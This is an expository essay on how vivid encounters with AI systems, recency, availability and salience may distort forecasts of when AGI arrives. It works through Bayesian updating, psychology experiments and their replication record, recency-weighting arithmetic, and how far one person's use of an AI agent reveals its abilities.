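# Recency and availability effects from vivid encounters with AI systems

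## What does it mean for a vivid encounter to distort an AI forecast?

Recency and availability effects are people's tendencies to lean on information that arrived lately or comes easily to mind, sometimes more than its value as evidence warrants. People who estimate when advanced AI will arrive also use AI systems, watch demonstrations and read the news, so a striking experience with a new system might move their estimates further than it should. In the months between major releases, when nothing striking happens, their estimates might drift too far the other way.

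In a hypothetical case, a forecaster gives even odds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, will arrive by the end of 2034. One evening she tries a new coding agent, a program that writes and tests software on its own after a short instruction. She asks it to match a charity's donation records against its bank statements, a job she would have expected to take her two weeks. The agent finishes in forty minutes. Astonished, she changes the year in her forecast from 2034 to 2030 that night.

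Whether she made a mistake depends on three separate questions:

- What did the agent do? It completed one program of one kind, with a certain amount of help. A log of the session would settle this.
- What does that performance show about the arrival date of AGI? The answer needs an argument that leads from bank statements to most cognitive work.
- How strongly does she feel and remember the evening? This is a fact about her, and it bears on the date only so far as her feeling tracks the agent's performance and what that performance implies.

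The encounter distorts her forecast if the strength of the impression moves the date further than the performance justifies.

An AI agent's performance on one task can be a poor guide to its broader abilities. In spring 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described trials of AI agents in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. On large software projects with easily checked results, the agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work. On a hard AI research task, the same set-up made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. Someone who saw only the software projects would form a different AI timeline from someone who saw only the research task.

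A small technical improvement can also leave a strong impression. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in *November Inflection* (2026), described moments when models improve incrementally but cross "an invisible capability line", after which they can solve much harder coding problems. An agent that almost finishes a job may save its user no time, while a slightly better one may save two weeks. That gain is real, but it is a poor measure of how much the technology improved.

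### Forecasts, medians and definitions

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI will exist. The forecaster in the example might give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2034 and 75% by the end of 2050, with the remaining 25% covering later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, here the end of 2034. Another forecaster could have the same median but give AGI only a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and it would take much stronger evidence to move that forecaster's median to 2030 than to move the first forecaster's.

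Two median forecasts can be compared only if they concern the same event, and "AGI" has no settled meaning. Musser (2026) observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term began in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both declared that AGI was here. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

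Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score such predictions, set three forecasts from 2026 side by side:

- The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without a definition.
- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts an "Automated Coder". Its member Daniel Kokotajlo has a median of 2028.
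- LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as AI that surpasses top-decile experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Its median is 2050.

The Automated Coder is a narrower milestone than AGI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That could happen well before AI surpassed experts at most desk work, so part of the 22-year gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from the choice of milestone.

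The rest is real disagreement, because the AI Futures Project also forecasts an AI that matches or beats top human experts on virtually all cognitive tasks, which demands at least as much skill as LEAP's definition. In the discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader interpreted the project's charts as giving even odds of such an AI by July 2029, and the reply did not dispute this. Later in 2026, the project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly further.

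The same care applies when comparing one person's forecasts over time. If the forecaster in the example meant "most cognitive work" when she wrote 2034 and "most programming" when she wrote 2030, she answered two different questions, and we can't tell from the two dates how her expectations changed.

### How large should the update be?

An update is a change in a forecast after new information. Bayes' rule gives its proper size, and in odds form it is a single multiplication:

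posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a hypothesis against a rival before an observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

A median of 2034 means the forecaster's prior odds are 1 to 1 that AGI arrives by the end of that year rather than later or never. Suppose she judges that an agent this good, this year, is twice as probable if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the posterior odds are 2 to 1, and her probability of AGI by the end of 2034 rises from 50% to 67%.

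That result moves her median only to the end of 2032, assuming that the ratio of 2 applies equally to every year up to 2034 and that she had spread the 25 points between the end of 2030 and the end of 2034 evenly. She had given AGI a 25% chance by the end of 2030, which is odds of 1 to 3, and a median of 2030 raises those odds to 1 to 1. To justify that change, the evening would have to be three times as probable if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 as it is if AGI arrives later.

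For comparison, Redwood Research raised its probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, which implies a likelihood ratio of a little over 2. Redwood based the change on several models that beat expectations, demonstrations by others, its own trials and an expected increase in the computing power used for training. The question is different, but the comparison gives some idea of how much evidence a single evening would have to provide to justify a ratio of 3.

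Surprise is a poor guide to the likelihood ratio. It reflects how improbable an observation seemed beforehand, whereas the ratio compares the observation's probability under two hypotheses. An event with a 2% chance if AGI is near and a 1% chance if AGI is far has a ratio of 2, and so does a much less surprising event with chances of 80% and 40%. An event with a 2% chance either way is very surprising but should not change the forecast.

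Forecasters rarely write these probabilities down, and an impression can enter a forecast where it is hard to check. When Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, several of the reasons in the AI Futures Project update were measurements, including new results from the evaluator METR on AI models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate.

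Another reason was a judgment about how long a task an AI must complete, 80% of the time, to count as an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo cut his median estimate from three years to one "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", a model from Anthropic. "Impressiveness" may summarize many careful observations, but it still determines how he converts AI performance into a forecast date, and a benchmark score alone cannot confirm that conversion.

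### Availability, vividness, recency and salience

Availability is judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman introduced the idea in *Availability* (1973) and stressed that it usually works well, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

Most of their experiments concerned things people can count, such as words that begin with a given letter. For events that seem to have no precedent, they conjectured that people construct stories leading from the present to the event, and judge the event probable if many stories come to mind or if one is especially compelling. The arrival of AGI fits that description well.

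Availability can distort a forecast on its own. Suppose the forecaster keeps every program the agent finishes in one folder and deletes its failures. Months later, a colleague asks her how often such agents succeed, and she thinks of the folder. Nothing in it is striking, recent or famous, but she overestimates the success rate because the successes are easier to recall than the failures.

Vividness is the concreteness, emotional force and closeness of a piece of information, as distinct from its value as evidence. This definition follows one by the psychologists Nisbett and Ross, which *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) describes as widely used. Experiments on whether vivid messages persuade better have given mixed results. An experiment could isolate vividness by having one forecaster watch the agent work while another reads a dull log of the same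 steps, errors and results. Both would keep full notes in front of them when they forecast, so neither would rely on memory. If the one who watched moves her median further, vividness accounts for the difference. The log has to be complete, because watching an agent recover from its own errors may teach something that a bare list of results leaves out.

A recency effect occurs when someone gives the latest information more weight than earlier information of equal value. Experimenters have found such effects when pieces of evidence conflict, even among people trained in the task, as in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993). Suppose a forecaster reads two equally thorough reports on the same agent, one of a success and one of a failure. She shows a recency effect if she forecasts an earlier date when she reads about the success second than when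 she reads about it first. The condition of equal value matters a great deal in AI forecasting because a test of this month's model is usually more informative about the present state of AI than a test of last year's. A forecaster who gives the newer test more weight for that reason is not biased.

Salience is how strongly something draws attention, through personal experience or through coverage. In *Salience*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) trace it to contrast with the surroundings, surprise and prominence. They argue that people give salient things too much weight relative to everything else. Suppose two companies release agents with the same measured ability in the same month, but only one release gets much news coverage. A forecaster has tried neither agent and has both sets of results. If the widely covered release changes her forecast more, the difference is due to salience.

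Recency, vividness, salience and ease of recall are hard to separate in everyday life. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* gives two examples, neither from an experiment. Drivers who pass an overturned car commonly feel for a while that accidents are more likely, and the sight is recent, vivid, salient and easy to recall all at once. Tversky and Kahneman also supposed that seeing a house on fire affects a person's sense of the risk more than reading about a fire in the local paper.

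### Two predictions and a rival explanation

If vivid encounters distort AI forecasts, forecast timelines should shorten too much after salient launches and lengthen too much in quiet periods. A salient launch is a release that many people try or hear about within days, whatever its measured advance. Quiet periods are those without such a launch, whether or not measured progress continues. Similarly, people avoid risks after hurricanes and earthquakes and take them again as the memory fades, which Bordalo and colleagues attribute to salience.

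A vivid encounter distorts a forecast only if the forecast moves too much in response. A launch can be strong evidence, and a forecaster who ignored it would also be making an error. Some lengthening of timelines in a quiet period is correct too, because each year that ends without AGI removes the probability the forecaster had placed on that year. A pattern of shortening and lengthening timelines is suspect only to the extent that it exceeds what the evidence supports, or that the forecaster could have predicted the reversal.

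A rival explanation is that forecasts jump after launches because the encounter leads forecasters to correct for progress they could have foreseen but had neglected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had expected less than occurred. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Todd's own article of March 2025, which many readers had dismissed as hype, also turned out to be too cautious.

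*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar case from early 2026. The forecast was for the longest time horizon of any model at the end of 2026, measured at a 50% success rate on software tasks. Its median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for its successor, which had come out only two and a half months after it. This measurement upset the forecast without any vivid encounter.

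These results show that forecasters underestimated how well AI systems would perform over a particular period. They don't establish how many years earlier a forecaster should expect AGI as a result, because that depends on how performance relates to when AGI arrives.

Availability can also support the rival explanation. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of flood plains in which managers seemed to plan for losses no worse than those from floods they had recently lived through. A forecaster who has known only clumsy agents may likewise be unable to imagine a competent one. Availability would then have made her forecast date too late for months before the evening, just as it might make the date too early afterwards.

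Both explanations can apply to the same change of date. Suppose a careful reading of published test results a month earlier would already have justified a median of 2032. Then two of the four years she cut from her forecast that night would be an overdue correction, and she would need evidence from that evening to justify the other two.

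## How could one encounter come to weigh so much?

If the evening with the coding agent does not justify the other two years that the forecaster took off her date, something besides evidence moved her. Psychologists and economists offer several possible causes: the examples she can recall, how easily she recalls them, the vividness of the evening, its recency, and the fact that it happened to her. Experiments and surveys support these to very different degrees. None of the experiments described here tested people who forecast AI. Participants, many of them students, judged things like letters, lists of names, advertisements and their own character, so the results show how a judgment can go wrong but don't measure how often AI forecasts do.

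### Availability

Availability can mislead people only if they can sense how readily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman tested this first. They showed 42 participants sets of nine letters and gave them seven seconds to guess how many words they could build from each set in two minutes. Across sixteen sets, the average guesses correlated at 0.96 with the number of words participants produced. People can judge quickly and accurately how easily examples would come to mind, without first recalling them.

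The best-known study in the series tested whether people use that sense of ease to judge frequency. It used five consonants, K, L, N, R and V, each of which is more common as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Words are easier to search for by their first letter, so people who rely on availability should pick the first position. Of 152 participants, 105 picked the first position for most of the letters and 47 picked the third. The median participant thought each letter came first twice as often as it came third. Paying participants for accuracy in another version made no difference.

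The famous-names study is closer to the forecaster's situation, because participants heard each name once and then judged the whole list from memory. In some of the recorded lists of 39 names, 19 belonged to very famous women and 20 to less famous men, and in others the sexes were reversed. One group wrote down the names they remembered, recalling on average 12.3 of the very famous names and 8.4 of the less famous ones. A second group of 99 people judged whether the list held more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the very famous names.

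Someone who had read about 39 trials of AI agents, 19 of them famous successes and 20 of them obscure failures, could make the same mistake and think that agents succeeded more often than they failed. Outside the laboratory, news coverage may have the same effect as fame. The study's lists were almost evenly split, so it shows that fame can sway a close judgment, but it doesn't measure how far fame could sway one that isn't close.

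Tversky and Kahneman also used availability to explain why people see correlations that do not exist. They played a recording of word pairs, some closely related, such as "knife" and "fork", and some unrelated, such as "head" and "fork". Both kinds occurred equally often, but participants thought they had heard the related pairs more often. Chapman and Chapman had earlier found, in work on clinical judgment, that such illusions persisted even when the true correlation was negative. A forecaster who strongly associates astonishing demonstrations with rapid progress might similarly overestimate how often rapid progress has followed them.

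The letter study has held up less well than its place in textbooks suggests. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, noted that there seemed to be only one published replication, which was one page long. They also discussed Lopes and Oden's objection that 12 of the 20 English consonants are more common in first position than in third, but Tversky and Kahneman had used only exceptions to this pattern. A participant who knew the general rule but not the exceptions would have had a sensible reason for giving the wrong answer.

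Sedlmeier and colleagues then measured ease directly in German speakers. They asked 131 students to write down as many words as they could in ten seconds with a given letter in first or second place, and timed another 20 students as they searched for a single word. Searching by first letter was faster for every letter tested. Across three studies, people's judgments of how common letters were in each position generally followed the true proportions, although they overestimated low ones and underestimated high ones. If ease drove these judgments, people should have thought that all the letters were more common in first place.

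The replication atlas kept by FORRT, a project on reproducible research, lists one replication of Tversky and Kahneman's letter study, from 2016, and records it as a success. That verdict is based on participants' numerical estimates, which favoured the first position by half a standard deviation. When people simply chose between the positions, the bias almost disappeared. Of 3,088 people, 1,612 (52%) favoured the first position for most of the letters, compared with 69% in the original study. As a group, they were wrong about K and L, right about N, and evenly divided on R and V.

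People seem to keep a fairly good count of things they meet thousands of times, such as letters, so availability is less likely to mislead them about how common those things are. Most forecasters haven't watched thousands of agents attempt two-week jobs, so the famous-names study is a better guide to their estimates. It supports the modest claim that an estimate made from memory will lean towards whatever is easiest to remember.

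### The feeling of ease

Participants in the famous-names study may have gone wrong in either of two ways. They may have recalled more famous names than obscure ones and judged from that lopsided sample, or they may have found the famous names easier to recall and taken that ease as a sign that there were many. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990) observed that the classic experiments cannot separate what people recall from how easy it feels to recall it, and they designed an experiment that could.

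In one experiment, 40 female students in Germany described either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively or, in other groups, unassertively. Most people can think of six easily and find twelve hard. The students then rated their own assertiveness on a ten-point scale. Those who had described six assertive occasions gave themselves 6.3 on average, while those who had described twelve gave themselves only 5.2, although they had written down twice as much evidence. For unassertive occasions the ratings rose, from 5.2 after six to 6.2 after twelve. The students apparently reasoned that if examples were so hard to find, the trait could not be typical of them.

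Each group had only nine or ten students, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a second experiment with 158 students, the differences were about half as large but statistically significant. In a third, the effect disappeared when the experimenters gave students another explanation for the difficulty they felt. If the same holds for AI, someone who easily recalls three jobs an agent did well might think better of agents than someone who struggled to list twelve.

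In *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) combined 582 effect sizes from 263 such studies in 142 papers. In the experiments closest to the original design, asking for few rather than many examples had a correlation of 0.25 with the judgment. They also found signs that null results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this publication bias lowered the correlation to 0.16 or 0.19, depending on the method. In studies that measured the feeling of ease, it accounted for only about half of the effect.

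*Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* found that the effect was weaker among people with expertise or firm attitudes, which describes many AI forecasters. The effect was also less secure when people recalled one thing and judged another, as when they listed good or bad points of New York and then said how far away the city felt. In that group of studies, correcting for publication bias left an estimate of 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Recalling what an agent did with some bank statements and then predicting when AGI will arrive looks more like this indirect kind of judgment than like rating one's own assertiveness after recalling assertive acts.

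Large attempts to repeat the original experiment have found no effect. In 2021, Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer reported three studies of eyewitnesses, each with more than 300 participants, in which ease of recall didn't affect the witnesses' confidence. They then reran the assertiveness experiment with 661 people and also found no effect. In three of their four studies, participants did find the longer lists harder to produce, as intended, but they didn't draw the expected conclusion from the difficulty.

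The harshest assessment is Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?*, a critic's reanalysis of the data in Weingarten and Hutchinson's meta-analysis. It attributes much of the surviving effect to seven data points from samples of fewer than ten people, six of them from a single dissertation. When the critic weighted each result by sample size, the corrected effect fell to 0.006. In a new collection of 128 published tests, 83% were statistically significant, but the critic's model implied that only about 8% should be. Most direct replications of the assertiveness experiment reported success, but the critic points out that their samples were about as small as the original's and finds signs of publication bias. A much larger replication by Yeager and colleagues, which the critic also cites, found no significant effect among 1,325 people.

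This critique gives large samples more weight, so a handful of them determine the answer, a weakness its author partly concedes. The author also allows that a few variants of the effect may be real, such as the one for judgments of how expensive a shop is, perhaps because people have no settled opinion about it. Many people may also have no settled opinion about when AGI will arrive. Still, two large samples have failed to show the original effect, and the feeling of ease is an unlikely explanation for a four-year change in a forecast. Availability also involves judging from a lopsided sample of memories, which does not depend on that feeling, so the criticism doesn't apply to it.

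### Vividness and stories

In 1982 the psychologists Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence on whether vivid messages persuade more than dull ones and judged the effect to be "weak if existent at all" (quoted by Blondé and Girandola). The effect may seem obvious anyway because people are wrong about what persuades them. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which participants rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a dull one, even though it changed their attitudes no more than the dull one did. So a forecaster's feeling that a demonstration was overwhelming doesn't show that it changed her forecast, and her past forecasts would be better evidence.

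Blondé and Girandola's own meta-analysis is more favourable to vividness. They pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than dull ones, and intentions to act by 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means that the average person who got the vivid version scored higher than about 62% of those who got the dull one.

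The true effect is probably smaller. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported a null result without giving the averages, and including those results would have lowered the estimate. They could use only 27 of the 57 eligible articles. Of the four experiments of their own that they included, the three with fewer than 100 participants produced effects on attitude of 0.45 to 0.54, while the largest, with 142, produced none. Four experiments are too few to prove anything, but finding large effects in small samples and none in a bigger one is a common sign of an inflated average.

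These experiments typically compare a photograph with a diagram, or concrete words with abstract ones. A forecaster's choice between one striking case and a table of test results is closer to a choice between an anecdote and statistics. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers that compared the two. It found that anecdotes persuaded more when people were emotionally engaged, for example by a severe threat, a health issue or something that affected them personally. Statistics persuaded more when the stakes were low or fell on others. The meta-analysis *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025) also found that stories raised people's sense of risk, while the effect of statistics depended more on the circumstances.

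A programmer who watches an agent do her job is likely to be more emotionally engaged than someone filling in a quarterly survey about AGI. If the pattern carries over to AI, vividness would distort forecasts most among people who see their own work or safety at stake, including many who care enough to make such forecasts.

A story can also come to outweigh a statistic because people remember it better. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) gave participants information either as a statistic or as a story about a single case, then measured their beliefs immediately and again a day later. Statistics had the larger effect at first, but after a day their effect had fallen by 73%, while the effect of stories had fallen by 32%.

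The difference is large enough that a story can have less effect than a statistic at first but more the next day. Suppose a published test result raises a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2034 by 10 points and a colleague's story about an agent raises it by 6. At the rates that Graeber and colleagues found, 2.7 points of the test result's effect would remain the next day, compared with about 4 points of the story's. At those rates, a story with two-fifths of a statistic's initial effect would match it after one day.

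According to an earlier version of *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, people remember stories better than statistics mainly because stories are more distinctive. A percentage is hard to recall because it resembles the many others a person has seen, while a story resembles fewer other memories. People recalled a statistic better when the researchers reminded them of the context in which they had seen it. AI forecasters may be unusually exposed to this problem because they read many similar benchmark scores, but unlike the participants, they can look the scores up.

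Stories may also affect people who think they are immune. In experiments by Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), respondents were more confident in beliefs they formed after false stories than in beliefs they formed after false numbers, even though the beliefs formed after stories were further from the rational answer. The effect also appeared among people who reported that the story had not influenced them. So when a forecaster says she has discounted a demonstration, that is weak evidence that she has.

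The direct effect of vividness is thus small and uncertain. Its effect through memory looks stronger, though the evidence comes from fewer studies. A direct effect should move the forecast too far on the evening of the encounter, whereas an effect through memory might leave it reasonable that night and make it drift later, as the forecaster forgets the test results but still remembers the evening.

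### Recency and the order of evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final estimate. A forecaster who doubles her odds and then halves them ends up where she started, as does one who halves them first. In 1992 the psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn proposed that people update differently, in an account called the belief-adjustment model. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe the basic process in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*. When a person gives an estimate after each piece of evidence, the current estimate serves as an anchor, and the person adjusts it according to how strongly the new piece supports or contradicts it.

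The size of the adjustment depends on the anchor. The higher the current belief, the more a piece of bad news lowers it and the less a piece of good news raises it, an assumption that Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call a contrast or surprise effect. In a simple version, with belief measured from 0 to 1 and the strength of each piece of evidence written as s:

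after good news: new belief = old belief + s × (1 − old belief)

after bad news: new belief = old belief − s × old belief

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that agents can handle most office work, then reads two reports, one of a success and one of a failure, each with a strength of 0.4. If she reads the success first, her belief rises to 70%, and the failure then lowers it by 0.4 of those 70 points, to 42%. If she reads the failure first, her belief falls to 30%, and the success then raises it by 0.4 of the 70 points remaining to 100%, to 58%. The order alone changes her final belief by 16 points, and in both cases the later report has more effect.

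The model predicts that order should have no effect on the final belief when all the evidence points the same way. For example, two successes with strengths of 0.4 and 0.2 raise belief from 50% to 70% to 76% in one order, and from 50% to 60% to 76% in the other. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) draws the same conclusion for auditors, who also collect evidence piece by piece. If the model is right, a run of impressive launches would produce no recency effect, but an impressive launch followed by a disappointing one would.

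The gap between the two orders also grows with the strength of the reports, from 16 points when both have strength 0.4 to 64 points when both have strength 0.8. Experiments support at least the direction of this prediction. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* reports larger recency effects when the conflicting pieces of evidence were further apart in subjective value. Opinion about AI often swings between strong claims of success and strong claims of failure, the conditions in which the model predicts the largest order effects.

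Recency has better experimental support than ease of recall or the direct effect of vividness, because the model made specific predictions in advance and the experiment confirmed several of them. It applies most clearly to people who revise an estimate after each piece of evidence, such as a forecaster who posts a new date after each AI launch. Hogarth and Einhorn also predicted and observed recency in complex tasks when people gave a single judgment at the end. But most of these experiments last one sitting, with evidence arriving minutes apart, so the results may not apply to AI launches that are months apart.

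### Personal experience

Economists have studied much longer periods. In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used decades of surveys of American households to test whether the economy people have lived through affects the risks they take. People who had experienced low stock-market returns during their lives were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own shares, and more pessimistic about future returns. Recent returns had a stronger effect than those from long ago.

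In their later paper, *Learning from Inflation Experiences* (2016), Malmendier and Nagel studied forecasts directly. They found that people's expectations of inflation leaned towards the inflation they had lived through, so expectations differed by age even though everyone could look up the same history of prices. Young people, who had fewer years to draw on, reacted more strongly to the latest figures. With Zhen Yan, they later found that lifetime experience also helped to predict the inflation forecasts of members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, so professional knowledge evidently did not remove the effect.

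Personal experience could affect AI forecasts in a similar way. Two forecasters may read the same published results but forecast different dates because one spent 2026 working with coding agents and the other last tried a chatbot in 2023. However, experience with AI may add more to the published evidence than experience with inflation does. The inflation rate, which anyone can look up, contains most of what a shopper knows about prices in general. A person who uses an agent every day may learn things about it that no published score records, and giving weight to those things would not be a bias.

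Someone whose experience with AI ended in 2023 could also predict too late a date because of that experience, like the forecaster who has encountered only clumsy agents.

### How much difference does recency weighting make?

Malmendier and Nagel described people's learning about inflation with a simple rule, and the same rule shows how recent experience could move a date for AGI. Suppose a forecaster keeps a running estimate of the pace of AI progress, with 1.0 as the normal pace, and revises it after each new reading:

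new estimate = old estimate + w × (observation − old estimate)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap that she closes. She ignores the reading if w is 0 and disregards everything before it if w is 1.

Say she has had twenty readings of 1.0, so her estimate is 1.0. A salient launch then gives a reading of 3.0, and the quiet period after it gives six readings of 0.5. She believes the work remaining before AGI would take ten years at a pace of 1.0, so she divides ten by her estimate to get the number of years left. To keep the arithmetic simple, the amount of remaining work stays fixed.

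A forecaster who treats all readings equally gives the 21st reading a weight w of 1/21, the 22nd a weight of 1/22, and so on, so her estimate is the plain average. One who weights recent readings heavily might use a w of 0.3 every time. Malmendier and Nagel's results for inflation suggest a w in between, about three divided by the number of readings so far.

| Weight on each new reading | Pace after the launch | Years left | Pace after the quiet period | Years left |
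|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting (1/n) | 1.10 | 9.1 | 0.96 | 10.4 |
| Three times equal weighting (3/n) | 1.29 | 7.8 | 0.86 | 11.7 |
| Constant weight of 0.3 | 1.60 | 6.3 | 0.63 | 15.9 |

All three forecasters saw the same 27 readings. Between the launch and the end of the quiet period, the equal-weight forecaster's predicted wait changes by a little over a year. The forecaster with a weight of 0.3 goes from predicting 6.3 years to predicting 15.9. Her estimate of the pace passes the equal-weight estimate after two low readings, when both forecasters expect a wait of about 9.6 years, and it keeps falling. Underestimating the pace produces a larger error than overestimating it because the wait is the work divided by the pace. As the estimated pace approaches zero, the predicted wait grows without limit.

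The same rule gives a rough estimate of how much weight the forecaster gave her evening with the coding agent. If she tried the agent at the end of 2026, she moved her median from 8 years away to 4, which amounts to doubling her estimate of the pace. To do that after a single reading of 3.0 and a long run of 1.0, she would have needed a w of 0.5, which gives one evening as much weight as everything she had learned before it. If she had given the evening the same weight as each of twenty earlier readings, her median would have moved only from 8 years away to 7.3.

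Recency weighting and vividness also lead to different forecasts after the launch has passed. With a constant weight of 0.3, the launch makes up 30% of the estimate at first, but only 3.5% after six more readings, slightly less than the 3.7% it would have under equal weighting. By then the launch barely affects the recency-weighted forecaster's estimate, and the quiet months have made her date too late. If vividness or ease of recall drives her forecast, the launch should keep more than an equal share for as long as she remembers it, and the quiet months should move her less. Recency is therefore the more likely explanation if she soon returns to a later date, and vividness is more likely if she stays at the earlier one, unless the launch really was strong evidence.

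Equal weighting is best when the true pace never changes and the readings differ only by chance. If the pace changes, old readings become out of date, and weighting recent ones heavily can give a better forecast. Suppose that after twenty readings of 1.0 the true pace doubles for good, and the next six readings are all 2.0. The equal-weight forecaster then estimates a pace of 1.23 and expects to wait 8.1 years. The forecaster with a weight of 0.3 estimates 1.88 and expects to wait 5.3 years, close to the correct answer of 5.

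How heavy the weight should be depends on how much the pace moves compared with how noisy the readings are. For a quantity that drifts at random, a result that goes back to the economist John Muth in 1960 leads to the best constant weight:

w² / (1 − w) = variance of the change in pace between readings / variance of the error in a reading

A weight of 0.3 makes the left-hand side 0.13, and the square root of that is about 0.36. So 0.3 is the right weight if the true pace typically shifts between readings by about 36% of the typical error in a reading. It is too high if the readings are very noisy or the pace is steady, and it may be too low if the pace changes a lot and the readings are accurate.

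Two forecasters can therefore disagree about w without either being biased. Someone who thinks AI has begun to speed up its own development has reason to expect changes of pace and to give the latest readings more weight. Todd found that nearly everyone underestimated 18 months of AI progress. This could be because forecasters relied on old readings for too long while the pace rose, though their estimates may also have been too low from the start. A single reading of 3.0 could be the first sign of a faster pace or a chance result at the old one. The next few readings would help to distinguish the two, but the forecaster had none of them on the night she changed her date.

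## How much does using an AI system reveal about what it can do?

How much weight the forecaster should give a new measurement depends partly on how large its error is likely to be, so she needs some idea of how accurately one evening's use measures what an AI agent can do. She can ask which cases she sampled, what scale she used and how far the result might be from the truth.

### The choice of tasks

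The forecaster tried the agent on one job. A single success proves that the agent can do such a job at least once, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the agent succeeds. Even three successes in three tries would not settle that, because an agent that completes only half of such jobs has a one in eight chance of completing three in a row.

She also chose the job herself, and it suited an AI agent because the records were digital and each match was either right or wrong. Suppose she wants to know whether the agent is broad, able to do 50% of office jobs, or narrow, able to do 20%. If she had drawn a job at random, a success would be 2.5 times as probable with the broad agent as with the narrow one. But on jobs with digital records and clear answers, the broad agent might succeed 90% of the time and the narrow one 75%, so her success would be only 1.2 times as probable with the broad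 agent.

Experienced users sort tasks by whether they want AI's help. In a trial that began in August 2025, software developers submitted tasks without knowing whether they would be allowed to use AI on them. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR (2026) that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. People who sort their daily work this way mostly see AI working on the tasks it does best.

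### What is hard for people and what is hard for AI

People who see a success on one task have to decide what it implies about other tasks. When they judge another person, the difficulty of the task is a good guide. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) modeled this reasoning and tested whether people also apply it to AI.

In the model, each person has a single level of ability and each task a single difficulty. As tasks get harder, a weak student's success rate falls proportionally faster than a strong student's. Suppose the strong student solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while the weak student solves 90% and 20%. A correct answer to an easy problem has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in favour of the strong student, compared with 3 for a hard problem. Mistakes are more informative on easy problems, where the weak student is five times as likely to make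 one, than on hard problems, where the weak student is only twice as likely to.

The reasoning fails when different tasks are hard for people and for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person, but its success rate was about the same on the problems people found easy as on those they found hard. So a correct answer to a hard problem was no better a sign of its general ability than a correct answer to an easy one.

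The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's results expected a different pattern. On average they gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% for the hardest, which was too low. In the next part of the experiment, participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved one problem, saw its answer to another, and then estimated again. A correct answer raised their estimates more if the problem it solved was hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux's regression implies a difference of about 13 percentage points between the easy and hard problems they used. Mistakes lowered estimates more if the problem was easy for people, but the difference was smaller, about 5 points.

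A forecaster who reasons like these participants will be more impressed when an AI system completes a two-week job than a two-hour one. That is sometimes correct, because models tend to fail more often at tasks that take people longer. METR's time horizon is a useful measure only because of this tendency. But human working time is a poorer guide when comparing different kinds of work, such as the software projects and the AI research in Redwood Research's trials. A forecast of AGI depends on comparisons across nearly all kinds of cognitive work, where human difficulty is least reliable as a guide.

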